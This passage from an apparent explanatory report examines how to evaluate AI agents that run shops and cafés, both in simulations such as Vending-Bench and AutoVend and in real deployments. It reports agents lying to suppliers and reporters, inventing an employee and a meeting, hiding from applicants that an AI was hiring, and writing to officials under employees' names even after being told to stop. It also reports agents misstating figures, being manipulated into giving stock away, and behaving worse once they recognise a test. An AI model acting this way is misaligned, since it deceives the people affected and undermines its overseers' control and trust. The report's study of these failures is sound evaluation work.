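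The score also leaves out what the agent costs to run. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), model fees for a simulated year were $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol, which lied to some suppliers, averaged $14,428. GPT-6 Astra averaged about $1,090 more, but subtracting the fees reduces its lead to about $380.

### AutoVend

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can divide its stock and attention between several places, which a single vending machine can't test. One agent runs 20 machines for 180 days at factories, campuses, apartment blocks, offices, and commercial sites such as hotels. It starts with 40,000 Chinese yuan (CNY) and can choose from 1,372 products. Orders normally take three days to reach a shared warehouse, which charges rent for every unit. Each visit to a machine costs 35 CNY, however much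 the agent does there, so frequent small top-ups lose money.

The demand rule is based largely on six months of real sales from 99 machines in China. Each product's pull depends on its popularity, the type of site, the weather and the price. Products compete with one another and with the option of buying nothing. If the whole shelf and the option of buying nothing each have a pull of 100, the formula gives 50 purchases on an average day. Doubling the shelf's pull raises that to 67.

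Shi and colleagues checked the rule against eight weeks of sales not used to fit it. Its estimate of total volume was within 0.7% of the actual figure. For a single machine in a single week, it was off by about 47%, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated the machine's recent average. They assumed how customers respond to prices and did not check that assumption. Under it, a price 10% above the reference price reduces a product's appeal by between 20% and 28%, depending on the site. AutoVend results are therefore better evidence of an agent's skill at stocking than at pricing.

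The baseline is a stocking policy with no AI model in it. It estimates demand from the past 30 days, refills the machines weekly and tries out small price changes. It sets stock levels by comparing the cost of running out with the cost of having too much. For example, if a missed sale loses 2 CNY of profit and a leftover unit costs 0.50 CNY in rent and spoilage, the policy stocks enough to meet demand 80% of the time, because 2 ÷ (2 + 0.50) = 0.8.

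| Agent | Final net assets (thousand CNY) | Gain per dollar of model fees (CNY) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 1,117 |
| Rule-based policy | 211 | none paid |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 1,920 |

All five agents made money in each of their three runs, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the baseline policy. GLM-5.3-Flash more than tripled its money, so it would look like a success without that baseline. The policy had an advantage because its authors also wrote the simulator. Shi and colleagues did not test Gemini 4 Carbon or GPT-6 Astra, the leaders on Vending-Bench 2.

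The agents lost money in ordinary ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but it left machines completely empty on a quarter of machine-days. In one run, Kimi K3 had 2,158 units of a product that was no longer selling and ordered 80 more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash once paid for a visit to add four items to a machine it had visited the day before.

GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $240 a run in model fees and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about $3, but GPT-6.1 Sol's gains were 175,000 CNY higher. Ranking the agents by gain per dollar of fees, which puts DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first and GPT-6.1 Sol last, is therefore misleading for an operator with one set of 20 machines. The ratio matters more to an operator whose machines each earn very little, because the fees could then exceed the profit.

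### The builder's choices

A builder first has to decide whether a script or an AI model will play the suppliers. Scripted suppliers, like AutoVend's, sell at fixed prices. They are cheap to run, treat every agent the same and can't be manipulated, but they can't test negotiation. A supplier played by an AI model can answer any email, including one that nobody anticipated. But an agent may earn more by manipulating this model than by trading well. Andon Labs acknowledged that in Vending-Bench 2 a perfect strategy would include persuading suppliers to give their goods away. Also, if the builder replaces the model that plays the suppliers, new scores can't be compared with old ones. A sensible compromise is to let a model write the emails while a script enforces the lowest price that the supplier will accept.

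Publishing the demand rule lets outsiders check it, but future models may learn it in training. In its Vending-Bench 2 runs, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the 2025 paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. 新智元 reported that the model also suspected a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and a customer's complaint was a test question. This was partly right, because the designers had included both kinds of event on purpose. Yet the model finished only twelfth, with $9,628. It missed out on wholesale prices by placing small orders, and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought its caution explained only part of the poor result.

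AutoVend's instructions describe in general terms what affects demand but leave out the numbers. A builder could also publish the formula and draw new numbers for every evaluation, so that a model that remembers the paper still has to learn its own market. Andon Labs has also tried "digital clones", which copy a real business into a simulation. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, they are meant to be easier to repeat than a live trial and harder to recognise as a test. Scores from any simulation may still not predict real results.

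An evaluator who does only a few runs can miss occasional failures. If an agent collapses in one run out of five, the evaluator will miss the problem about half the time with three runs, a third of the time with five, and 1% of the time with twenty. Twenty runs with GPT-6 Astra would cost $16,200. Vending-Bench 2 scores are usually averaged over five runs, and AutoVend scores over three. Shi and colleagues also used the same simulated world for every run, which makes the comparison between agents fairer, but the ranking might differ in another city or a colder year.

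Long runs also cost more, but they reveal slow decline. In 13 of the 15 AutoVend runs, the business grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45. Seasons and leftover stock may explain some of the slowdown, but a test that stopped on day 45 would not have shown it. Fixing the number of days, as Vending-Bench 2 does, is also better than fixing the number of messages. Under the first version's limit of 2,000 messages, an agent that checked its stock carefully had fewer days in which to sell, because the checks used up messages.

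The most important choice for an evaluator with a list of legal duties is whether the simulation makes it possible for the agent to break the law. The first Vending-Bench had no tax office, permits or employees. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attributed poor sales to its location, looked up the permits for a new site and tried to get a federal tax number, but nobody in the simulation could issue either.

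AutoVend includes one duty, which is to remove expired food. Customers keep buying expired food left on the shelf, and the agent is fined 1,000 CNY for each expired item it sells. The main results report each agent's waste but not how many expired items it sold, which a legal evaluation would need. The fine is also certain and far larger than the profit on a snack, so an agent's records would not show whether it removed old yoghurt to obey the law or to save money.

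To tell these apart, the builder needs to include some duties that are profitable to breach. Suppose a supplier emails on day 120 that a batch of nut bars contains an allergen missing from the label, and the agent still has $180 worth in stock. The software can record every bar sold after that email without charging a fine or sending an inspector. An agent that acts only to increase its balance will keep selling the bars. The software should count the sales even if the agent never opened the email, because the danger to a customer with an allergy is the same.

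## Whether simulated results carry over to real businesses

A high simulation score is useful to an operator only if agents that do well in the simulation also tend to do well in real businesses. Hardly anyone has tested this for AI agents, but researchers have spent decades studying a similar question about people. *Validating Business Simulations* (Faria and Wellington, 2005) reports that universities have used business simulation games since 1957 and that more than 200 were in use in the United States by 1998. Students in these games run competing invented companies, and several researchers asked whether the winners went on to become successful managers.

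### Fidelity and validity

*Fidelity, Verifiability, and Validity of Simulation* (Feinstein and Cannon, 2001) defines fidelity as the degree to which a simulation resembles the real situation. Physical fidelity covers how things look and feel, and functional fidelity covers the information people get and the responses open to them. In a simulated business, putting a logo in a supplier's emails adds physical fidelity, while having the supplier go bankrupt with the agent's deposit adds functional fidelity.

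Verification means checking that a simulation's software works as its builder intended, for example that Vending-Bench deducts its $2 fee every day. Validation means checking that conclusions from the simulation hold in the real world.

Internal validity concerns cause and effect inside the simulation. A marketing game is internally valid if advertising raises demand in a sensible way and players notice and respond. The first Vending-Bench fell short in one respect because its limit on messages penalised agents for checking their stock.

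External validity is the extent to which results apply outside the simulation. A game used as a test has it if winning takes skills that real businesses need. Feinstein and Cannon warned that a game could be internally valid but "externally disastrous" if it taught patterns that don't exist in real markets. An evaluator choosing an agent for a shop mainly needs a kind of external validity called predictive validity, which is how well simulation scores predict results in the shop.

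### Game winners five years later

In 1982, Norris and Snyder published the first study that followed players of business games into their careers. They found no link between a team's results in a game and its members' promotions or pay rises five years after graduation. Wolfe and Roberts (1983), in *A Longitudinal Study of the External Validity of a Business Management Game*, suspected that the study had missed a link because the game was simple and the researchers had graded teams rather than individual players.

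In one study, 142 final-year students each ran a simulated company alone for ten weekly rounds, competing against seven rivals. Five years after graduation, 82 of them reported on their careers. Those who had ranked higher in the game tended to earn higher salaries, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 depending on how success in the game was measured. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) The correlations between game rank and job satisfaction were 0.18 to 0.20. Game rank was also positively correlated with promotions and salary growth, but these correlations were not statistically significant.

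These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.25 means that rank in the game accounts for about 6% (0.25²) of the variation in salary. With 82 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.03 and 0.44. Grades in the student's main subject predicted salary about as well as the game did, and students with good grades also tended to win. Adding game earnings to grades and aptitude scores still improved the prediction somewhat, but Wolfe and Roberts used a procedure that selects the best-fitting predictors, which tends to exaggerate their importance in a small sample.

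Wolfe and Roberts (1992), in *Peer Group Indicators of the External Validity of Business Games*, followed 142 of 159 students for five years and compared their careers with how teammates had ranked one another on seven points, such as leadership and influence on decisions. All seven rankings correlated with later promotions (0.20 to 0.35) and five with income (0.16 to 0.21), but none correlated with job satisfaction. The significance threshold was a loose 10%, but 15 of the 28 correlations passed it, compared with about three expected by chance. The study resembles a test of agents less than the earlier one does, because it measured teammates' opinions instead of the company's profit. A confident, likeable student may impress teammates and later bosses without being good at business.

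These studies also could not show that the games taught players anything. In *Demonstrating the Learning Effectiveness of Simulations*, Anderson and Lawton (1997) pointed out that success in the game and at work might both depend on skills the student already had. Their later review, *Business Simulations and Cognitive Learning* (2009), concluded that researchers had made little progress in 25 years in objectively measuring what players learn.

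That objection is serious for a teacher, but an evaluator wants to predict an agent's performance and doesn't need the simulation to teach anything. The problem with the grades does matter to the evaluator, because if a general test of the model's ability predicts profit equally well, there is little reason to pay for a simulated year of vending.

The figures for students may understate how well simulated results carry over for agents, because a student ages five years and chooses an industry between the two measurements, while an agent can be the same model in both. But the games did not need to test whether players could open a bank account or recognise a prank, since students could be expected to do both. An agent might be good at stocking and pricing and still fail at either.

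### Why realistic looks are a poor guide

A simulation that looks like a real shop is not necessarily valid. Feinstein and Cannon regarded such believability as only the perception of validity. They cited studies, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, in which greater fidelity did not make training more effective and sometimes overwhelmed beginners. In medicine, Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues noted in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* (2014) that several studies had found no relationship between the fidelity of patient simulators and how well they taught.

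That research is about training, so it bears only indirectly on tests, but the same reasoning applies. A test of whether an agent reorders in time can use a plain table of sales and deliveries, without a picture of a shelf. And a simulated supplier can write flawless emails yet be far easier to manipulate than a real one.

Even if a simulated market follows the same patterns as real ones, that is limited evidence that a winning player could run a real company. In a database of over 3,800 real businesses, companies with better products earn higher returns. Faria and Wellington found the same pattern in a game, with a correlation of 0.58 across 451 product lines, although it was only 0.47, 0.23 and 0.12 within the three types of product. Faria had co-written the game, and an author who believes that quality pays will probably write a rule that rewards it, in which case the match with real businesses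 shows only that the rule works.

### What simulated shops leave out

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the differences between simulation and reality into four categories: what the agent observes, what actions it can take, how the world responds, and what counts as success. The table applies these categories to a shop.

| Difference | In a typical simulation | In a real shop |
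|---|---|---|
| Observation | Tools return clean, complete text | A supplier's website breaks halfway through an order, or a delivery note is unreadable |
| Action | Every account works from the start | A bank wants a passport and a code sent to a phone |
| Response | Customers buy according to a formula | Customers probe for free goods, an employee calls in sick, an inspector turns up |
| Success | The bank balance | Profit, lawful conduct and staff who are willing to stay |

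Researchers have studied simulated customers more than any other part of these simulations. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou and colleagues compared 31 AI models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models were more uniform and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, pushed back less when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent more favorably. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) summarises work by Naous and colleagues, who trained simulated users on real conversations and found that assistants did substantially worse with them.

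Nobody in these experiments had much reason to cheat. At the Stockholm café, a customer asked for a 99% discount, and the agent agreed. A simulation with only polite customers would not have revealed that weakness.

Simulations can also make an agent look worse than it is. Seshadri and colleagues tested agents on retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. An agent's success rate also changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Real staff can also help an agent, as the Stockholm baristas did when the bread was late.

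### How noise weakens a correlation

Even if a simulation measures the right skills, its scores may correlate only weakly with real results, because both contain luck. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of outcome)

Here r is the correlation, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between agents. Repeating a test helps estimate its reliability. Faria and Wellington describe an experiment in which researchers took the winners of 25 five-company games and replayed each winner's decisions against four new rivals. Eighteen won again, compared with about five expected by chance, so winning that game was not mostly luck.

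Suppose the true correlation between simulated and real performance is 0.7. The simulation has a reliability of 0.8, because the evaluator can average several runs. The real outcome has a reliability of only 0.4, because each agent runs one shop, and its profit also depends on the street, the weather and the local newspaper. Then:

observed r = 0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.7 × 0.57 ≈ 0.40

The evaluator would conclude that the simulation explains 16% of the differences in real results, when the true figure is 49%.

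More simulated runs would barely raise the observed correlation, which would reach only 0.44 even if the simulation were perfectly reliable. Giving each agent five real businesses and averaging the results would raise it to 0.55, because the average is more reliable than a single result. The reliability of an average of k results is k × R ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R), where R is the reliability of one result. With R = 0.4 and k = 5, that is 2 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.77.

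The same formula somewhat raises the estimated correlation for students. In 1992, Wolfe and Roberts compared the salaries that people reported with what they remembered a year later, and found a correlation of only 0.66. If the 1983 salary data were equally reliable, and the game's reliability was 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a true one of about 0.34.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. But if both settings use the same scaffold, a model that suits it will score higher in both, and the correlation will be too high for anyone planning to use a different scaffold.

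### When the model recognises a test

Business students always knew they were playing a game, but evaluators usually hope an agent doesn't know it is being tested, because it may behave differently if it does. The ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness.

Recognizing that a shop is simulated has already affected AI agents' decisions. In a 2026 talk, Petersson described how Claude Fable, considering a refund for a defective item, reasoned that it could skip the payment because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 often recognized that it was in a simulation. It sometimes used this as an excuse for misconduct and sometimes worried about penalties built into the software.

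Andon Labs has also told a model that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. Backlund told Latent Space that the model then behaved worse. This is better evidence than a stray remark in a transcript, because the company changed the instructions and observed the result. But Backlund gave no figures, and a model might take such a statement as permission to misbehave.

Outside business, models can also tell tests from real use better than chance. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than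 that company's older ones.

Li and colleagues' results depended heavily on the question they asked. When asked about the motivation behind certain transcripts of coding and office tasks, GPT-5.4 labelled almost none of them as tests, but it labelled about nine in ten as tests when asked where they came from. The researchers measured only whether a model can spot a test when asked, not whether it thinks about this unprompted or acts on it.

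Some models say, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, according to a 2025 study that Li and colleagues cite. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, a speaker reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one model's training. A model may also recognize a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could partly distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models they examined.

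The resulting bias can go in either direction. An agent that expects a grader may pay every refund in the simulation and then skip some in a real shop, so the simulation makes it look more honest than it is. An agent that thinks nobody can be hurt may cheat in the simulation but behave well with real customers. Simulated profit can also be misleading, since an agent that suspects a trap may turn down a good supplier. An evaluator therefore can't correct for this bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

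More realistic simulations may make models less likely to notice that they are in one. Nadeau concedes in *AI pulls back the curtain*, a commentary on models that doubt fake inputs, that all the examples would probably have looked obviously fake to a person too. Petersson said that Andon Labs' digital clones of real businesses greatly reduce models' awareness of being in a simulation, and that a model can't possibly tell for the first few turns after the business is copied. When asked on stage whether it was in a simulation, a clone of the San Francisco shop's agent answered that it ran a real shop.

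That answer is weak evidence, because an agent might give it regardless of what it suspected. Clones also seem better suited to single decisions than to a simulated year. Andon Labs used one to replay a real incident in which a Gemini model running a radio station had played a song associated with Nazi marches. The real station could show only that this had happened once, but the replays showed how often each model would do it. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini about half the time, while the Claude and GPT models always refused.

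### A study that would test the predictions

To test properly whether simulated results predict real ones, researchers would run the same agents in simulation and in real businesses, with the same model version and scaffold. They would randomly assign several real businesses to each agent and start all the businesses on the same day.

With the reliabilities in the example above, an 80% chance of detecting the correlation would require about 24 agents running five businesses each, or about 48 running one each. Forty-eight is probably more than the number of distinct models worth testing. Twelve models with two scaffolds each would make 24 agents, although two agents that share a model are not fully independent. Their 120 businesses would need $36,000 in starting money at $300 each, the amount Bottleneck Labs gave its agents, plus model fees and wages for supervisors. That is realistic for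 small online companies but not for cafés. With 24 agents, an observed correlation of 0.55 would still have a margin of error from about 0.19 to 0.78.

The evaluators should publish their predictions before the first real business opens. They should state how they expect the agents to rank, which outcome they will measure, when measurement will end and how they will count any business that the operator has to shut down. Otherwise they could look at revenue, profit and bank balance afterwards and report whichever best fits their predictions. They should also publish a rival prediction based on a general ability test, because students' grades predicted their salaries as well as the game did.

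A simulation that predicts profit well may still predict lawful conduct poorly, so the two predictions need separate checks. *SimVerity* (2026), which is about agents in physical settings, focuses on agents that pass in simulation and fail after deployment. Suppose 18 of the 24 agents break no law in the simulation, but six of those 18 break one in a real business. An operator who relied on a clean simulated record would then be wrong about a third of those agents.

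### How far existing results go

No published comparison comes close to this. No agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial earned any revenue, so a simulation had no revenue differences to predict. MMM-Bench rightly gave each model several companies, but it compared only three models, so a random guess at their ranking would be right one time in six.

The Stockholm café allows only one comparison between models' simulated and real results. Its GPT agent seemed to do better than the Gemini agent it replaced, and GPT-5.5 ranked above the Gemini models in Vending-Bench 2 at the time. Petersson cautioned that the two agents were hard to compare, partly because Gemini had run the café when it was getting a lot of publicity after opening.

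Models have also improved in both settings. Andon Labs' first real vending machines barely worked, and about six months later they worked reasonably well, while simulation scores were rising. But newer models are better at most things, so their scores on a chess test would probably have risen too. To show that simulated trading predicts real trading, a study would have to compare models released at about the same time.

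For now, evaluators have more reason to trust simulations for finding faults than for forecasting profits. If an agent promises a refund and never pays it, they can read the transcript and judge whether the same thing could happen in a real shop. They can't judge in the same way whether an agent that ends a simulated year with $15,000 would do as well in a real one.

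## Observing one real shop or café for months

The four best-documented long-running businesses run by an AI agent are Anthropic's office shop, a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs was involved in all four. These businesses have exposed agents to problems that no simulation designer had thought of. But most of what outsiders know about them comes from Andon Labs, its partner Anthropic, or reporters who visited for an hour or two.

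### Project Vend, phase one

Anthropic's first shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran it in the spring of 2025. It chose the stock and set the prices, and Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves.

Claudius did parts of the job well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. After an employee suggested taking pre-orders, it set up a "Custom Concierge" service. Anthropic reported that it also refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances.

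But the shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes, which it priced below what it had paid. Staff persuaded Claudius over Slack to provide discount codes, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. Claudius also invented the payment account during this phase.

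On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it could not wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. After noticing that it was 1 April, it wrote up a meeting with security that never happened, in which someone had supposedly explained that the episode was an April Fool's joke. It then returned to normal.

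Anthropic does not know what caused Claudius to claim to be human. The set-up had misled Claudius into believing it was using email when it was using Slack. The episode happened only once, so it does not show how often an agent would make such a claim. The invented meeting is a more practical concern, because an agent relies on its notes, and a false entry can mislead it weeks later.

### Phase two

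Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but it expected better tools and newer models to fix many of the faults. For phase two, it switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

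By the end of the phase, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple requirement that Claudius look up a new product's price and delivery time before answering a request for it. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but these were more realistic.

The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways fell by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop lost the full revenue from the sale in both cases. Seymour denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses.

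In one message, Seymour reported revenue so far of $2,649.20, a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The correct gap was $12,350.80, so an evaluator who took figures from the agents' messages would have copied the error.

A third agent, Clothius, designed custom merchandise, much of which sold at a decent profit. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, and this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine.

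Humans also had to intervene. During a vote on the supervising agent's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this and, after further confusion, announced that an employee named Mihir was the elected chief executive of the business. The people running the project had to take back control. Colleagues also stopped the onion contract and the job offer below minimum wage. Anthropic acknowledged that the agents needed "a great deal of human support", so the agents and the people helping them produced the better weeks together. The profit chart also can't show which change caused the improvement, because several overlapped and the staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

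### The newsroom machine

Anthropic's employees were trying less often to make Claudius misbehave, possibly because the novelty was wearing off, so the company let Wall Street Journal reporters test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. The agent had to order stock, set prices and make a profit. According to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), the reporters quickly manipulated it. They talked it into giving away its entire stock, and a Slashdot headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars. In *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence*, Saporiti called it the "socialist" vending machine.

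Reporters looking for a story put more pressure on a shop than ordinary customers do, so the loss is closer to a worst case than to a forecast of normal results. Still, the better margins in Anthropic's offices are weak evidence of how an agent would cope with people determined to cheat it.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and tasked Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with opening a shop and making a profit. It gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. In late April, Leib (2026) reported in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that rent was about $7,500 a month, and that Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth.

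Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and invited 20 candidates to interviews. RetailWire reported that the interviews lasted five to 15 minutes, that Luna did most of the talking, and that about half the applicants got an offer. Some offers came after about three minutes. But Luna rejected several people with strong computer science backgrounds because they had never worked in a shop, which is a defensible choice for a job at a till.

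Luna did not reliably tell applicants it was an AI, which was less defensible. It admitted this when asked, but left it out of the job listing on the grounds that disclosure would confuse candidates and put off good ones. The Stockholm job advertisement, by contrast, disclosed in its first line that an AI was hiring. The two agents ran on different models and may have had different instructions, so the difference doesn't show that either model is more honest. A rejected applicant who never asked may still not know an AI was hiring, so complaints would not reveal the problem.

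Luna also failed to schedule any staff for opening day. It falsely told a reporter that the shop sold tea. According to PYMNTS, it also made a false statement about the lease. The reporter lost nothing, but giving a customer the same answer could be a deceptive claim.

Luna monitors the shop through security cameras, and after seeing one image it tightened the rule on employees' use of phones. A still image can show a clerk holding a phone, but not whether the clerk was answering a supplier or whether the shop was empty. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article that Slashdot quoted. An evaluator should therefore keep the image and both versions of the rule, and ask the employee what was happening.

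The dismissal in August 2026 took much longer. Luna spent months warning the employee, who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and arranging extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs reminded it of its own attendance policy. According to Stan, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told reporters a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. SFGate, a local news site, gave further reasons for the dismissal, including snacks charged to the store's credit card.

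By mid-September, Luna's $100,000 was down to $60,000. SFGate's reporter found no other customers in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon, and had to buy a soda from Luna by telephone because the clerk was not allowed to sell it. The $60,000 probably leaves out some costs. Five months' rent and the first $15,000 of stock come to $52,500 before wages, so sales would have to be far better than any visitor has described for the balance to have fallen by only $40,000.

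### Andon Café

Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, initially ran on Google's Gemini. When Andon Labs sent it the lease, it listed urgent tasks, such as registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers, obtained the outdoor seating permit and hired two baristas. It sold 300 coffees for $952 to a customer who wanted to give them away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Both deals may have depended on the café's fame.

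Mona handled daily ordering badly. In the first two weeks it missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. A barista came in on a day off to receive one of them at 5 a.m. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. The baristas displayed its odder purchases on a shelf for customers, including some of the 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves it had ordered.

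More seriously, Mona wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under an employee's name because it expected officials to answer a human faster. PYMNTS reported that Andon Labs told it to stop and that it then did the same thing under a different colleague's name. Mona may have forgotten the instruction or read it as applying only to the first colleague. The transcript might show which, and the two problems would need different remedies. Willison (2026) objected to the experiment because it burdens outsiders, such as the police and suppliers.

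By June, Andon Labs had switched Mona to GPT-5.5. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the barista Kajetan Grzelczak found the new version much more of a micromanager. It counted supplies down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. On the day of the visit, the café had no cinnamon buns because Mona had not ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable.

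The article also describes a 150-person event that Mona booked without telling the staff, and a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery whose driver had no key or door code. It doesn't date either incident, though the delivery may be the one from the first two weeks, so readers can't tell whether Gemini or GPT-5.5 was responsible. Tuutti reported that the café was still open and unprofitable by 12 November.

### The labour inspection

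The café is also known for passing a Swedish labour inspection. The best source is Petersson, who told the story around the time of a Fortune conference on 1 June 2026. Lichtenberg reports that the country's "labor protection authorities" took an interest in the café and that it passed. Lichtenberg does not name the authority, date the visit or describe what the inspectors checked, and elsewhere refers to "inspections" in the plural.

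The agency was most likely the Swedish Work Environment Authority, which inspects health and safety at work, according to its *Work environment work and inspections*. If so, the result would be some evidence about the baristas' working conditions, but not about food safety or tax.

OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, is inconsistent about whether the agent caused harm. It reports that no direct harm has occurred, and then that the agent's management has directly led to violations of labour rights. An evaluator could ask the authority for the inspection record, since official documents in Sweden are generally open to the public.

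### What to log from the first day

Many of these gaps exist because nobody published a continuous record. An evaluator can't go back and count the customers who came in April, so the records have to start on the day the agent does. At Andon Café, the agent started well before the café opened on 18 April; the screen on the wall counts from 15 March. An evaluator who had started at the opening would have missed the deposit, most of the hiring and the food registration, which involved many of the café's legal duties.

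| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Model version, instructions and tools, with start and end times | Did Gemini or GPT-5.5 forget the 150-person event? |
| Every applicant, and when each learned that an AI was hiring | How many people did Luna interview without telling them? |
| A weekly stock count by a human | Did the over-ordering stop after the change of model? |
| All hours worked, including unplanned ones | How many days off did the baristas lose? |
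| Visitors through the door, and press coverage | Did customers leave because of the service or because the novelty wore off? |
| All letters to and from the authorities | Who signed them, and what did the inspectors check? |

Unplanned working hours are easy to overlook. A barista who gives up a Sunday morning to meet a delivery van may not complain, and if the time is unpaid, the accounts show only the cost of the groceries.

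### Recording human help

When a Hacker News reader asked for logs of human and AI decisions at Andon Market, Luna replied with a description of its week and said it made most of its decisions without human input. This may be true but misleading. Suppose an agent makes 40 decisions a day and humans step in 12 times a month. The agent makes 99% of the decisions alone, but the other 1% might include a dismissal, a permit and the month's largest order.

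Each entry in the intervention log should give the time, the person, who started the exchange, what the agent was about to do, and what the human said or did. Luna's dismissal of the late worker would need at least three entries:

1. Andon Labs asked Luna to look up its attendance rules.
2. Andon Labs asked whether the worker was still a good fit.
3. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

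Most headlines left out the first two, but without them there might have been no recommendation to review. The wording of the second question may also have led the agent to its answer. To check, the evaluator could give a copy of the agent the same records, ask only whether anything about the staff needs attention, and see whether it mentions the lateness.

The log should include routine approvals as well as refusals. Claudius had to check with a human before every purchase. If the human turned down one order in ten, some of the shop's profit was due to that person's judgment.

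Help that employees give without telling anyone is harder to record. Felix, a clerk at Andon Market, sometimes ignores Luna's instruction to check something in the back because that would leave the sales floor unattended. He told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist, though he also considered Luna a decent manager. An evaluator could take a few minutes at the end of a shift to ask each employee which instructions they had ignored, corrected or anticipated, since most people will have forgotten by the next week.

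### Dating changes to the scaffold

Anthropic marked on its profit chart when Claudius got the customer-tracking system and when each new machine opened, which is more than most operators publish. But Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up throughout, so there was no clear boundary between the two phases.

The evaluator should save the old and new versions of everything that is changed and record the exact time, the reason and the expected effect. The reason matters because operators tend to change things after a bad week. Weekly profit in a small shop depends heavily on chance, so an unusually bad week is likely to be followed by a better one even if nobody does anything. An operator who rewrites the instructions after every such week will therefore see profit improve after most rewrites, including useless ones. Changing one thing at a time, on dates fixed in advance, avoids this error, but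 an operator who finds the agent impersonating people should stop it immediately.

Changes outside the scaffold need dates as well. The laser etching machine made some tungsten cubes profitable without any change to the model.

### What one business can prove

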